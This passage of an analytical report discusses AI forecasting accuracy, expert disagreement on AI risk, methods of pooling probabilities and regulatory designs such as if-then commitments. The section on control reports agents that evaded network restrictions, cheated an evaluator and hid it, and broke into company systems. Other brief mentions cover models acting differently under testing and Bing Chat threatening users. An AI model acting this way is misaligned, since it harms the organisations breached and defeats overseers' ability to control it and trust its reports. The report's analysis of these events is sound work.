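Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised this to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At 75%, changes that take a year in the scenario would take 16 months in reality. The November update by Lifland and colleagues adds that AI may be speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. That figure relies on METR's rough estimate of progress at Anthropic and covers only one part of the scenario, so it doesn't replace the 70–90% estimate.

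The pace also depends on which predictions the authors count and how they average them. Some things happened faster than in the story. Todd notes that it put the leading AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The political predictions were less accurate. In the story, China begins merging its AI projects into a single national effort by mid-2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that this has apparently not happened. The authors' biggest error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI, at least on the survey they had chosen to measure it. One would expect this pattern if capabilities are easier to forecast than their social effects. None of these checks covers the endings, where the story moves furthest from existing trends.

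#### Whether a good story passes for a forecast

Marcus argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the scenario relies on storytelling where it needs evidence. *AI 2027* describes one future vividly and gives no probabilities for the alternatives. Marcus compares this to an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a woman called Linda who had cared about social justice as a student. Most people judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to be true, even though people find it easier to believe.

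To show how unlikely the darker ending is, Marcus supposes that it needs eight independent things to happen, each with a 5% chance. The probability of all eight is about 4 in 100 billion. This calculation is much weaker than the point about Linda. The 5% is invented, and the steps are not independent, because an AI that can do all AI research makes the later advances more likely. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all eight would be about 17%. A low probability for the exact story also does not make the broader danger unlikely, because the danger could arrive in many other ways. Marcus also wrongly expected AI agents to stay at the demonstration stage for years. By April 2026, Anthropic's employees were estimating that AI made their coding four times as fast, although they probably overestimated the speedup.

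In an interview with jasmi.news, Kokotajlo answered the charge that *AI 2027* was science fiction by saying that its events were the team's best guess, and that the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it only afterwards to make it more engaging. This answers the suspicion that they chose the plot for effect, but it doesn't show how confident they were. The year 2027 was their *modal* date for artificial general intelligence, the single most likely year, but they thought it somewhat more likely to arrive later than that. Lifland's median for the programming milestone was 2030, three years after it happens in the story. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the top of the page to explain the difference, presumably because so many people had missed it.

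### Asking what would happen if

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends *anticipatory ethics*, which means looking for the moral problems of a new technology early enough to change its design, without claiming to know how everything will turn out. Lazar would replace the question of what AI agents will do to society with a conditional one: if agents gain certain abilities and institutions stay roughly as they are, which of their features would make particular harms or benefits more likely? For example, a few large platform companies dominate the digital economy, so agents that act for millions of users could concentrate power further. Designers and regulators can work on this danger without knowing whether power will become more concentrated.

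Lazar thinks this kind of work is especially worthwhile when four conditions hold:

- The technology is improving quickly.
- Discoveries may reach the whole of society soon after researchers make them.
- The best and worst possible outcomes are very far apart.
- People have some means of influencing the outcome in advance.

He argues that AI meets all four conditions, but calls the second contentious because other researchers expect AI to spread through the economy slowly. He replies that it will spread unevenly. Companies can send a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a software update, even if hospitals take years to use it. On the fourth, he thinks ethicists have more influence over AI than over, say, cloning, because developers can build values and safeguards into the system.

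To limit speculation, Lazar would normally stay within the technological horizon, where today's AI and institutions are still a useful guide. He suspects that even *transformative AI*, which would rapidly change almost every part of society, lies within it. If such AI arrives within about ten years, he argues, it will probably resemble current systems in its basic design, the same companies will probably build it, and it will enter a society much like today's.

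The argument from design is the weakest part of Lazar's case. He notes that DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, has an architecture similar to that of GPT-2, from 2019. But GPT-2 struggled to produce a coherent page of text, and someone who understood it perfectly could still have failed to foresee what R1 would do. The argument that society will be familiar works better for the day transformative AI arrives than for the years afterwards, when AI would be changing the institutions that the analysis treats as fixed.

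Lazar recognises this difficulty and suggests two more cautious tasks that do not require predicting what society will look like. Ethicists can examine a company's stated goal on its own terms. For instance, a company might build a superintelligence that is safe and obedient but still leave citizens with no control over it. Ethicists can also look for assumptions that would stop being true. Political theories mostly assume that people have roughly similar abilities and need one another, which would no longer hold if software that can copy and merge itself counted as a person.

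#### Nordmann's objection

In "If and Then" (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised a way of reasoning in the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer starts with an "if" about a technology that might never exist, moves to a "then" about consequences that need attention now, and so ends up treating a possibility as something to prepare for. In one of his examples, the reasonable claim that withholding a treatment for ageing might amount to murder, if people could conquer ageing, becomes an accusation that anyone who doubts scientists will conquer it is an accomplice to murder. Nordmann also worried that imagined problems would use up the limited attention people have for real ones.

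Lazar replies that a conditional projection can't add to hype, and that worrying about one problem doesn't necessarily take attention from another. The reply about hype is logically correct, since "If agents become reliable, power will become more concentrated" doesn't imply that agents will become reliable. But Nordmann's complaint is about how writers and readers use such sentences, and the reception of *AI 2027* suggests he was right to worry. *AI 2027* stated its uncertainty from the beginning, yet people who had taken 2027 as its prediction still had to be corrected.

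The objection is weaker when there is independent evidence for the "if". Immortality is about as remote as it was in 2007, whereas AI agents have gone from unreliable prototypes to breaking into computer systems. People who use conditional reasoning can also guard against the slide by giving a probability for the "if" and asking whether their proposal would still be worthwhile if that condition turned out to be false. A rule that companies must report break-ins by their agents would be cheap and useful even if agents stopped improving. Redesigning the tax system for an economy without human workers would be much harder to justify in that case.

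### Whether foresight improves decisions

Foresight is popular with governments. By 2018, 18 American federal agencies were using at least one of its methods. But there is little evidence that it leads to better decisions, partly because practitioners have seldom checked. Instead, they usually count publications, ask participants whether they were satisfied, or look for mentions in official documents.

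One of the more informative studies in fp21's review compared how much foresight 70 firms practised in 2008 with how much they needed, then looked at their profitability in 2015. Profitability averaged 16% among firms whose efforts matched their needs and 10% among those that did one level too little or too much. This is encouraging, but foresight may not have caused the difference, because a well-run firm may be good both at judging how much planning it needs and at making money. Another study surveyed 66 firms and found that those using foresight were more likely to use foresight in their strategy, which Scherer points out is circular. Some researchers in the field also work as foresight consultants, which gives them a reason to find that it works.

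Case studies of foresight in government are mostly discouraging. Researchers studying exercises by Dutch provinces and towns struggled to connect them with any later policy. Twenty years after New Zealand's health sector wrote a set of scenarios in 1997, participants recalled that people had discussed them briefly and then forgotten them. A year after a workshop in Mali on the future of local farming, 92% of participants said it had helped them build relationships, but the researchers found no obvious change in policy. The US Coast Guard's experience is more encouraging. It began regular scenario exercises in 1998, and some of that planning reportedly helped it adapt quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Coast Guard has repeated the exercise every few years and involved more than 1,000 staff, which may be why it had more effect than a single workshop.

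Scored forecasts have a similar problem. Researchers can show that some forecasters are more accurate than others, but after a large tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, they found almost no sign that analysts or policymakers had used even the best forecasts. A fairer test of either approach would give it to randomly chosen teams and compare their decisions with those of the other teams. One study came closer to measuring decisions, and found that people were more likely to avoid the worst outcomes when analysts emphasised worst-case scenarios instead of the most likely ones.

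Foresight studies can also be too slow for AI. The Canadian government's foresight centre estimates that a study of a complex issue takes two to 12 months. The experts in the European Delphi answered in spring 2024, but the results did not come out until December 2025. By then, the European Commission had already proposed loosening the law the experts had been asked about.

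## Why experts still disagree about AI's impact

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests alignment methods at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He spoke after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). A few months earlier, the LEAP forecasting panel had estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 5% if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Hubinger's estimate for the worse disaster is at least twice the median expert's rapid-progress estimate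 for the smaller one, and it covers less than half the time.

LEAP's experts also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 a quarter of them put the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The top quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in more than half of the revenue from new American drugs in 2040, and the bottom quarter expected less than a tenth. The experts' professions explain very little of this disagreement. In 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, the researchers found a statistically significant difference in 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

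### Separating disagreement from doubt

A wide spread of forecasts can mean that experts disagree or that each of them is unsure. Statisticians separate the two by splitting the variance, a measure of spread:

total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their central forecasts

Suppose one economist expects growth of 2% and another expects 4%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each forecast then has a variance of 1. The variance between the two central forecasts is also 1, because each lies one point from their average. The combined variance is 2, half from each economist's own doubt and half from their disagreement. If both had expected 3%, all of the variance would have come from their own doubt.

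Across the LEAP questions that let experts express their uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to doubt and 51% to disagreement.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) studied what the disagreement was about. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts of the American economy from 69 economists, among others. The economists gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast each outcome both overall and under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The table shows where the variance in their forecasts came from.

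| Economists' forecast | Own doubt | Disagreement about AI's effects | Disagreement about AI's capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 84% | 16% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 80% | 19% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 60% | 40% | 0.2% |

Doubt accounts for more here than in LEAP, perhaps because decades of GDP figures keep economists' central forecasts close together. The last column is more surprising, because the economists did disagree about capabilities. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the median economist expected growth of 3.3% in 2030 under rapid progress and about 2.3% otherwise. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% therefore adds only about 0.13 percentage points to a growth forecast. Even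 when all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%.

This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about what AI will be able to do. The evidence may not settle the matter, because the rapid scenario combined office work with robotics, and two economists could accept it while imagining different capabilities. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because most economists who departed from the scenario did so in the same way, assuming AI would progress faster at thinking and slower at robotics. They also acknowledge that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts near past growth rates.

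The finding may not extend to catastrophes either. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, so the scenario a forecaster expects matters a great deal for that question.

### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by members of the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project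 and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned group and the sceptics forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

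The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds, and mostly chose ones that would be settled by 2030. For each question, they estimated the chance of a "yes" and what they would believe after either answer. Someone who puts the risk at 25% might give a question a 20% chance of a "yes", and expect to lower her estimate to 6.2% after a "yes" and raise it to 29.7% after a "no". The two later estimates, weighted by the chance of each answer, have to average 25%. If they averaged 15%, she would already have reason to lower her current estimate.

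At least half of each camp had a question roughly that informative, but the questions differed. The concerned group's best questions were about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power. One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement between the camps was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants' answers implied that resolving this question would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

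The researchers concluded that expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. Misunderstanding didn't explain it either, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

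The two camps' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics a 30% chance of at least one of a broader set of disasters, which included very low human well-being. Part of that agreement comes from the broader definition.

The researchers traced much of the remaining disagreement to worldview. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas sceptics wanted demonstrations. Twenty-two people can't represent everyone who argues about AI, and a concerned group recruited through a different network might have reasoned differently. Still, the study suggests that more discussion alone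 is unlikely to bring people like these to agree.

### Normal technology or rapid transformation

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the fullest case for expecting gradual change, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Electricity and the internet count as normal in their sense, so they expect AI to matter a great deal. (Narayanan is also one of LEAP's designers.) Their argument goes roughly like this:

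1. Better AI models affect society only after companies turn them into products and people reorganise their work around them. Factories needed about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs.
2. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, users and regulators slow adoption further.
3. Greater intelligence brings limited power, because some tasks have a ceiling. AI won't forecast elections much better than trained people, for instance, since much of the result is chance.
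4. People can keep control of AI with familiar tools such as restricted permissions, monitoring and audits, even if nobody can guarantee that a model has good aims.

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, expects rapid transformation. It emphasises that AI research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to change, because a company can immediately use its newest model to help develop the next one. If AI takes over the research, a few years of progress could take months. The resulting systems might then overcome obstacles that slowed earlier technologies and evade human control. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group argued in July 2026 that people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 to give the world time to prepare.

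For some time, both pictures can be right about how quickly AI spreads. The rapid picture requires AI companies to adopt AI quickly for their own research, and they have done so. Meanwhile, GDP and employment have barely changed, as the normal picture predicts. This lack of economic change is only weak evidence against rapid transformation, because most of the upheaval in *AI 2027* comes after AI has automated research. A better test will be whether hospitals, law firms and factories, once they have AI that can do most of their work, change faster than they did with computers.

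This year's mathematical proofs show that AI can far exceed most experts' expectations. But mathematicians can check a proof without persuading a customer or running a clinical trial, so the proofs are weak evidence of how quickly other fields will change. The prediction about forecasting still holds, since the best bots have roughly caught up with skilled human forecasters but haven't clearly overtaken them.

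The events of 2026 bear most directly on control. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes how agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions between May and July and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

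These incidents make it harder to argue that companies already control AI by ordinary means. A defender of the normal picture could reply that the companies used those means badly, and that people made aircraft safe by learning from crashes. But that approach works only if accidents stay small enough to learn from. *Who Can Say No?* rightly argues that stopping this year's agents gives no assurance that people could stop more capable ones, but it doesn't show that people would fail.

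The incidents also resemble the demonstrations that the sceptics asked for in 2023, though breaking into a computer system falls short of an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

### Why the disagreement lasts

Experts disagree only partly because they have seen different evidence. Staff at AI companies use models that outsiders haven't seen, but LEAP's industry staff made much the same forecasts as its other experts. The participants in the adversarial collaboration had eight weeks to share what they knew and still disagreed.

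Starting assumptions probably matter more. Suppose the two camps, which put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%, see an incident that both agree is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each camp multiplies its odds by ten. The concerned camp's odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71%, while the sceptics' probability rises to 1.2%. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70.

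Vague terms make some disagreements look larger than they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even with rapid progress. But the Delphi study's examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which a severe cyberattack could cause without killing anyone, while LEAP's definition required more than 800 million deaths.

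Self-selection affects who counts as an expert. People who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers than people who find the fear silly, who usually work on something else and publish nothing about it. Academic computer scientists have another reason to keep quiet. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), they became wary of speculation after the "AI winters", when earlier researchers' extravagant promises had given the field a bad name. Some of them say, when asked, that AI will soon surpass people at every mental task, but they "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

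Financial interests may bias some experts, but the effect is hard to measure. Company staff gain if people believe AI is powerful, and safety organisations depend on donors who believe it is dangerous. Yet the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, asked for the means to slow their own industry. A wish to sell more AI doesn't explain that request well, although a leading company might gain from a slowdown that applied to everyone. Financial interest also doesn't explain why superforecasters, who mostly don't work in AI, disagreed so strongly with the concerned experts.

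### What surveys of AI researchers can show

AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers since 2016. In its 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. About 14% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took the perspective of people who already believed AI threatened humanity's existence. If others declined for the same reason, the survey missed some people who would have given low estimates.

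The wording of the questions also changes the results. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two questions are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks. The proportion of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction also varied with the wording, from 38% to 51%.

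A broader criticism is that these surveys treat AI researchers as authorities on society. Researchers can know how to train a neural network without knowing how voters, armies or labour markets will react to it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. The surveyors concede that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting, but argue that everyone has to rely on educated guesses about AI and that researchers' guesses at least draw on knowledge of the technology. This argument is reasonable for questions about capabilities but weaker for extinction, which also depends on how governments and companies behave.

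Other surveys collect researchers' opinions instead of probability estimates. In the summer of 2024, University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers, of whom 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the opposite (Tech Brew, 2025). These results are consistent with the AI Impacts survey, in which 48% of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

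Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This policy preference doesn't reveal what they expect to happen. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% might want to slow down, and one who puts it at 20% might not, if she thinks a more reckless country would take the lead.

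### How much weight to give an opponent

Philosophers ask what someone should do when an *epistemic peer*, a person with the same evidence and equally good judgement, disagrees with them. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's equal share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. According to the *equal-weight view*, which Adam Elga defended in 2007, each should think the other is just as likely to be right as they are.

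Thomas Kelly defended the main rival to the equal-weight view, the *right-reasons view*, on which people should believe what the original evidence supports. He argued that if one friend added up the bill correctly and the other made a mistake, it would be odd to require both to adjust their beliefs equally, since that would ignore the numbers on the bill. Defenders of equal weight answer that the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure as the other, so neither can use the rule "stick to the correct answer".

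The existential-risk tournament gives some reason to treat the two camps on AI as peers, since its most accurate forecasters disagreed about the long run as much as everyone else did. But Elga pointed out that in disputes involving many connected questions, such as abortion, the two sides disagree about so much that neither has a neutral way to judge whether they are equally reliable. The camps in the adversarial collaboration had this problem, because they also disagreed about how far to trust long theoretical arguments. A sceptic could accept the equal-weight view and still deny that someone who relies on such arguments is a peer.

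A minister without a view of her own can't settle the matter by trusting her own reasoning. She might reasonably give both camps equal weight, but she would still need a way to combine their two numbers into one.

### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

The simplest method is to average the two camps' probabilities, which gives (20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2, or about 10%. Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and 0.12% means odds of about 0.0012. The square root of their product is 0.0173, which is a probability of about 1.7%. Both methods weight the camps equally, but the first result is about six times the second.

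| Forecasts | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 20% and 0.0012% | 10% | 0.17% |
| One of 20%, three of 0.12% | 5.1% | 0.45% |

The second row shows what happens if the sceptic becomes a hundred times more confident that there will be no catastrophe. The average hardly changes, while the geometric mean falls by a factor of ten. The average seems to give too little weight to such a large change of mind, but the geometric mean seems to give one very confident person too much influence. A single forecast of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts were.

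Averaging makes sense if the minister thinks one camp has the right model of the world and both are equally likely to be the one that does. The chance of catastrophe is then half of 20% plus half of 0.12%. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks both camps are estimating the same quantity, and each is as likely to overestimate it by any given factor as to underestimate it by that factor.

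The geometric mean also gives the same result whether the camps update before or after she combines their forecasts. After the incident that multiplies everyone's odds by ten, it gives 15% either way, while averaging gives 36% if the camps update first and 53% if she averages first. The average of forecasters' probabilities is also generally not well calibrated, even when every forecaster is, as Karger and colleagues mention in explaining their own method.

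Neither method corrects for who took part. The collaboration's organisers chose to include 11 people from each camp. With three sceptics for every concerned participant, as in the last row of the table, the average would have been about half as high and the geometric mean about a quarter as high. In all three rows, a regulator who had promised to act when the risk passed 5% would have to act if it used the average, but not if it used the geometric mean.

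## How to design rules when experts disagree

A regulator who waits for the experts to settle their dispute is still choosing a policy. If she passes no new rules for five years, developers will work under existing law and decide for themselves whatever it leaves open. Waiting may be the right choice, but she has to compare it with the alternatives.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research with more than 100 contributors, describes an *evidence dilemma* for governments. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Collingridge dilemma is about a technology becoming hard to change, and the evidence dilemma adds that rules can too.

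Some of the missing evidence doesn't exist yet. Researchers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. Tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards, partly because models increasingly behave differently when they are being tested. Other evidence exists only inside the companies, which know what went wrong during development and keep much of it to themselves. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

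### Whether to demand strong evidence first

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high bar of evidence favours inaction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The available evidence is not a fair sample of AI's risks, because companies choose what to publish and some harms are much easier to measure than others.
2. A government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore neglect harms that are new, hard to study or embarrassing to a company.
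3. Some rules would make companies produce the missing evidence.
4. So a lack of evidence is a reason to pass those rules now.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat produced threats against some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet, since lawyers advise them that a jury may see an engineer's written warning. New harms can also occur despite a good safety record. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986.

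The argument applies mainly to *process* rules, which govern how developers work, rather than *substantive* rules, which limit what they may do with their systems. In the food industry, requiring nutrition labels is a process rule and banning an ingredient is a substantive one. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban. They list 15 process measures that governments could adopt without deciding which risks are real, such as registering frontier models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

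The case for a higher standard of evidence is that rules can also do harm. A strict rule might delay a useful medicine or keep small companies out of the market, and these harms may be more certain than the disaster the rule is meant to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor add that there are no past cases for calibrating a probability of catastrophe. Without some standard of evidence, officials would also struggle to choose between competing fears. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took this position in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from large models, and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) warned in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments can easily ignore evidence because policymaking is messy.

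The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. In 2024 Bommasani and many of the same co-authors asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal policy", and they too supported incident reporting. But they didn't say whether governments should make it compulsory, and Casper and colleagues are right that voluntary reporting leaves the companies in charge of the evidence. Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they liken calls for evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics. The comparison shows that people can use such calls to cause delay, but some warnings are false.

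### Three policies in an invented example

In this invented example, a regulator has three options. The table shows the harm from each in arbitrary units, including harm done by the rules themselves.

| Policy | If AI proves benign | If AI proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Rules triggered by warning signs | 2 | 25 |
| Strict rules now | 10 | 10 |

Let *p* be the probability that AI is dangerous. Waiting has an *expected loss*, or probability-weighted average loss, of 100*p*. The expected loss is 2(1 − *p*) + 25*p* = 2 + 23*p* for triggered rules and always 10 for strict rules. Waiting is best when *p* is below about 2.6%, the point where 100*p* = 2 + 23*p*. Triggered rules are best from there to about 35%, where 2 + 23*p* = 10, and strict rules are best above that.

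Averaging the probabilities of the concerned and sceptical camps gave 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds gave 1.7%. At 10%, the expected loss is 4.3 under triggered rules and 10 under either waiting or strict rules. At 1.7%, it is 1.7 under waiting and 2.4 under triggered rules. The same forecasts therefore favour triggered rules if the regulator averages the probabilities, and waiting if she uses the geometric mean of the odds.

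She could avoid probabilities by using *minimax regret*, which means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best policy for the world she ends up in. If AI is dangerous, strict rules are best, at 10, so waiting has a regret of 90 and triggered rules have a regret of 15. If AI is benign, waiting is best, at 0, so strict rules have a regret of 10. That is the largest regret strict rules can have, and it is smaller than the largest for any other policy, so she would choose strict rules.

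This method avoids the argument about pooling, but it would select strict rules even if the chance of danger were one in a million. It is also sensitive to small changes in the losses. If triggered rules led to a loss of 19 in the dangerous case instead of 25, their largest regret would be 9 and the method would select them.

Expected loss also depends on guesses about how bad a disaster would be. Suppose a dangerous AI would do ten times as much harm under waiting and triggered rules, raising the losses to 1,000 and 250 respectively. Strict rules then have the lowest expected loss if we use the 10% figure, and triggered rules do if we use the 1.7% figure. Experts who agreed on the probability could still recommend different policies because they disagreed about the harm.

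### The main designs

#### Precaution

A precautionary rule restricts something because it might cause serious harm, without waiting for proof. In 2025 several AI companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards. These safeguards were a small burden, whereas a ban on training larger models would do far more harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

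The chief weakness of precaution is that disaster may be possible whether or not the regulator acts. Slowing AI might delay a cure or let a more reckless country take the lead, so the regulator can't decide what to do just by trying to avoid possible disasters. In the invented example, strict rules have the lowest expected loss only if the probability of an AI disaster is above 35%, and even the concerned camp's median estimate was 20%.

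#### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* specifies in advance what a developer will do if a model reaches a certain capability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that Holden Karnofsky, who set out the general form, argued that people could prepare this way without agreeing on whether the danger was close. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires safeguards for a model that could make existing routes to severe harm easier. If a model could open up new routes, OpenAI must halt development until its safeguards meet a higher standard.

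Karnofsky's argument works only if the preparations cause little loss. At the sceptics' probability of 0.12%, the triggered rules in the example do better than waiting only if they cause a loss of less than about 0.09 in the benign case, but the loss in the example is 2.

Triggered rules work only if somebody notices the warning sign in time and acts on it. Suppose monitoring accounts for the 2 units, a trigger that works leads to strict rules and a total loss of 12, and a trigger that fails leads to the full disaster and a total loss of 102. A loss of 25 in the dangerous case implies that triggers fail about one time in seven. If they failed half the time, the loss would be 57, and triggered rules would be best only if the probability of the dangerous case were between about 4.4% and 14.5%.

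Commitments to act when a trigger is reached may well fail often if the company that makes them can also rewrite them. In May 2025 Anthropic revised its safety policy in ways that outside observers thought weakened it, and no outside body could object or demand a justification, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the collective action problem. It still delayed a model in November, but without a promise, nobody outside the company could have counted on that.

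*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, softened its wording from saying in February 2025 that it "would" take certain steps to saying by August that it "may". Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) looked for such changes more systematically by tracing 710 commitments through revisions of AI companies' safety frameworks. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the significant changes, someone who read only the company's own account would not have learned that the commitment had changed in that direction. Counting vague mentions as disclosure lowered the figure to 30%. Companies left out 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one.

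One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and Zhu was the only person who checked it, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Companies may also have good reasons to drop a commitment, such as finding that a test doesn't work. But if they don't mention the change, outsiders can't judge the reasons.

In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that public bodies set their own triggers that automatically start an independent review or suspension. This would stop companies from changing the terms, but false alarms would also start a review or suspension. Xavier has not tested the proposal.

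#### Resilience

Resilience measures limit the damage from a shock or help people recover from it. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can keep backups offline so that hackers can't reach them. These measures work whether or not an attacker used AI. Because ordinary criminals also attack hospitals, offline backups may save a hospital enough money to be worth having however unlikely an AI catastrophe is.

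Some easy improvements still seem possible. Only 3% of the 375 AI tools for biology in one survey had any safeguards, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report of the same name. But there is little evidence of how well resilience measures work against harms from AI, and most of Bengio and colleagues' examples come from other fields. Backups would also do little to help people who had lost control of AI altogether.

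#### Review and expiry dates

Under a *review clause*, officials must reconsider a rule by a certain date, but it stays in force unless they change it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. Under a *sunset clause*, a rule lapses unless legislators renew it, so a deadlock ends the rule rather than preserving it.

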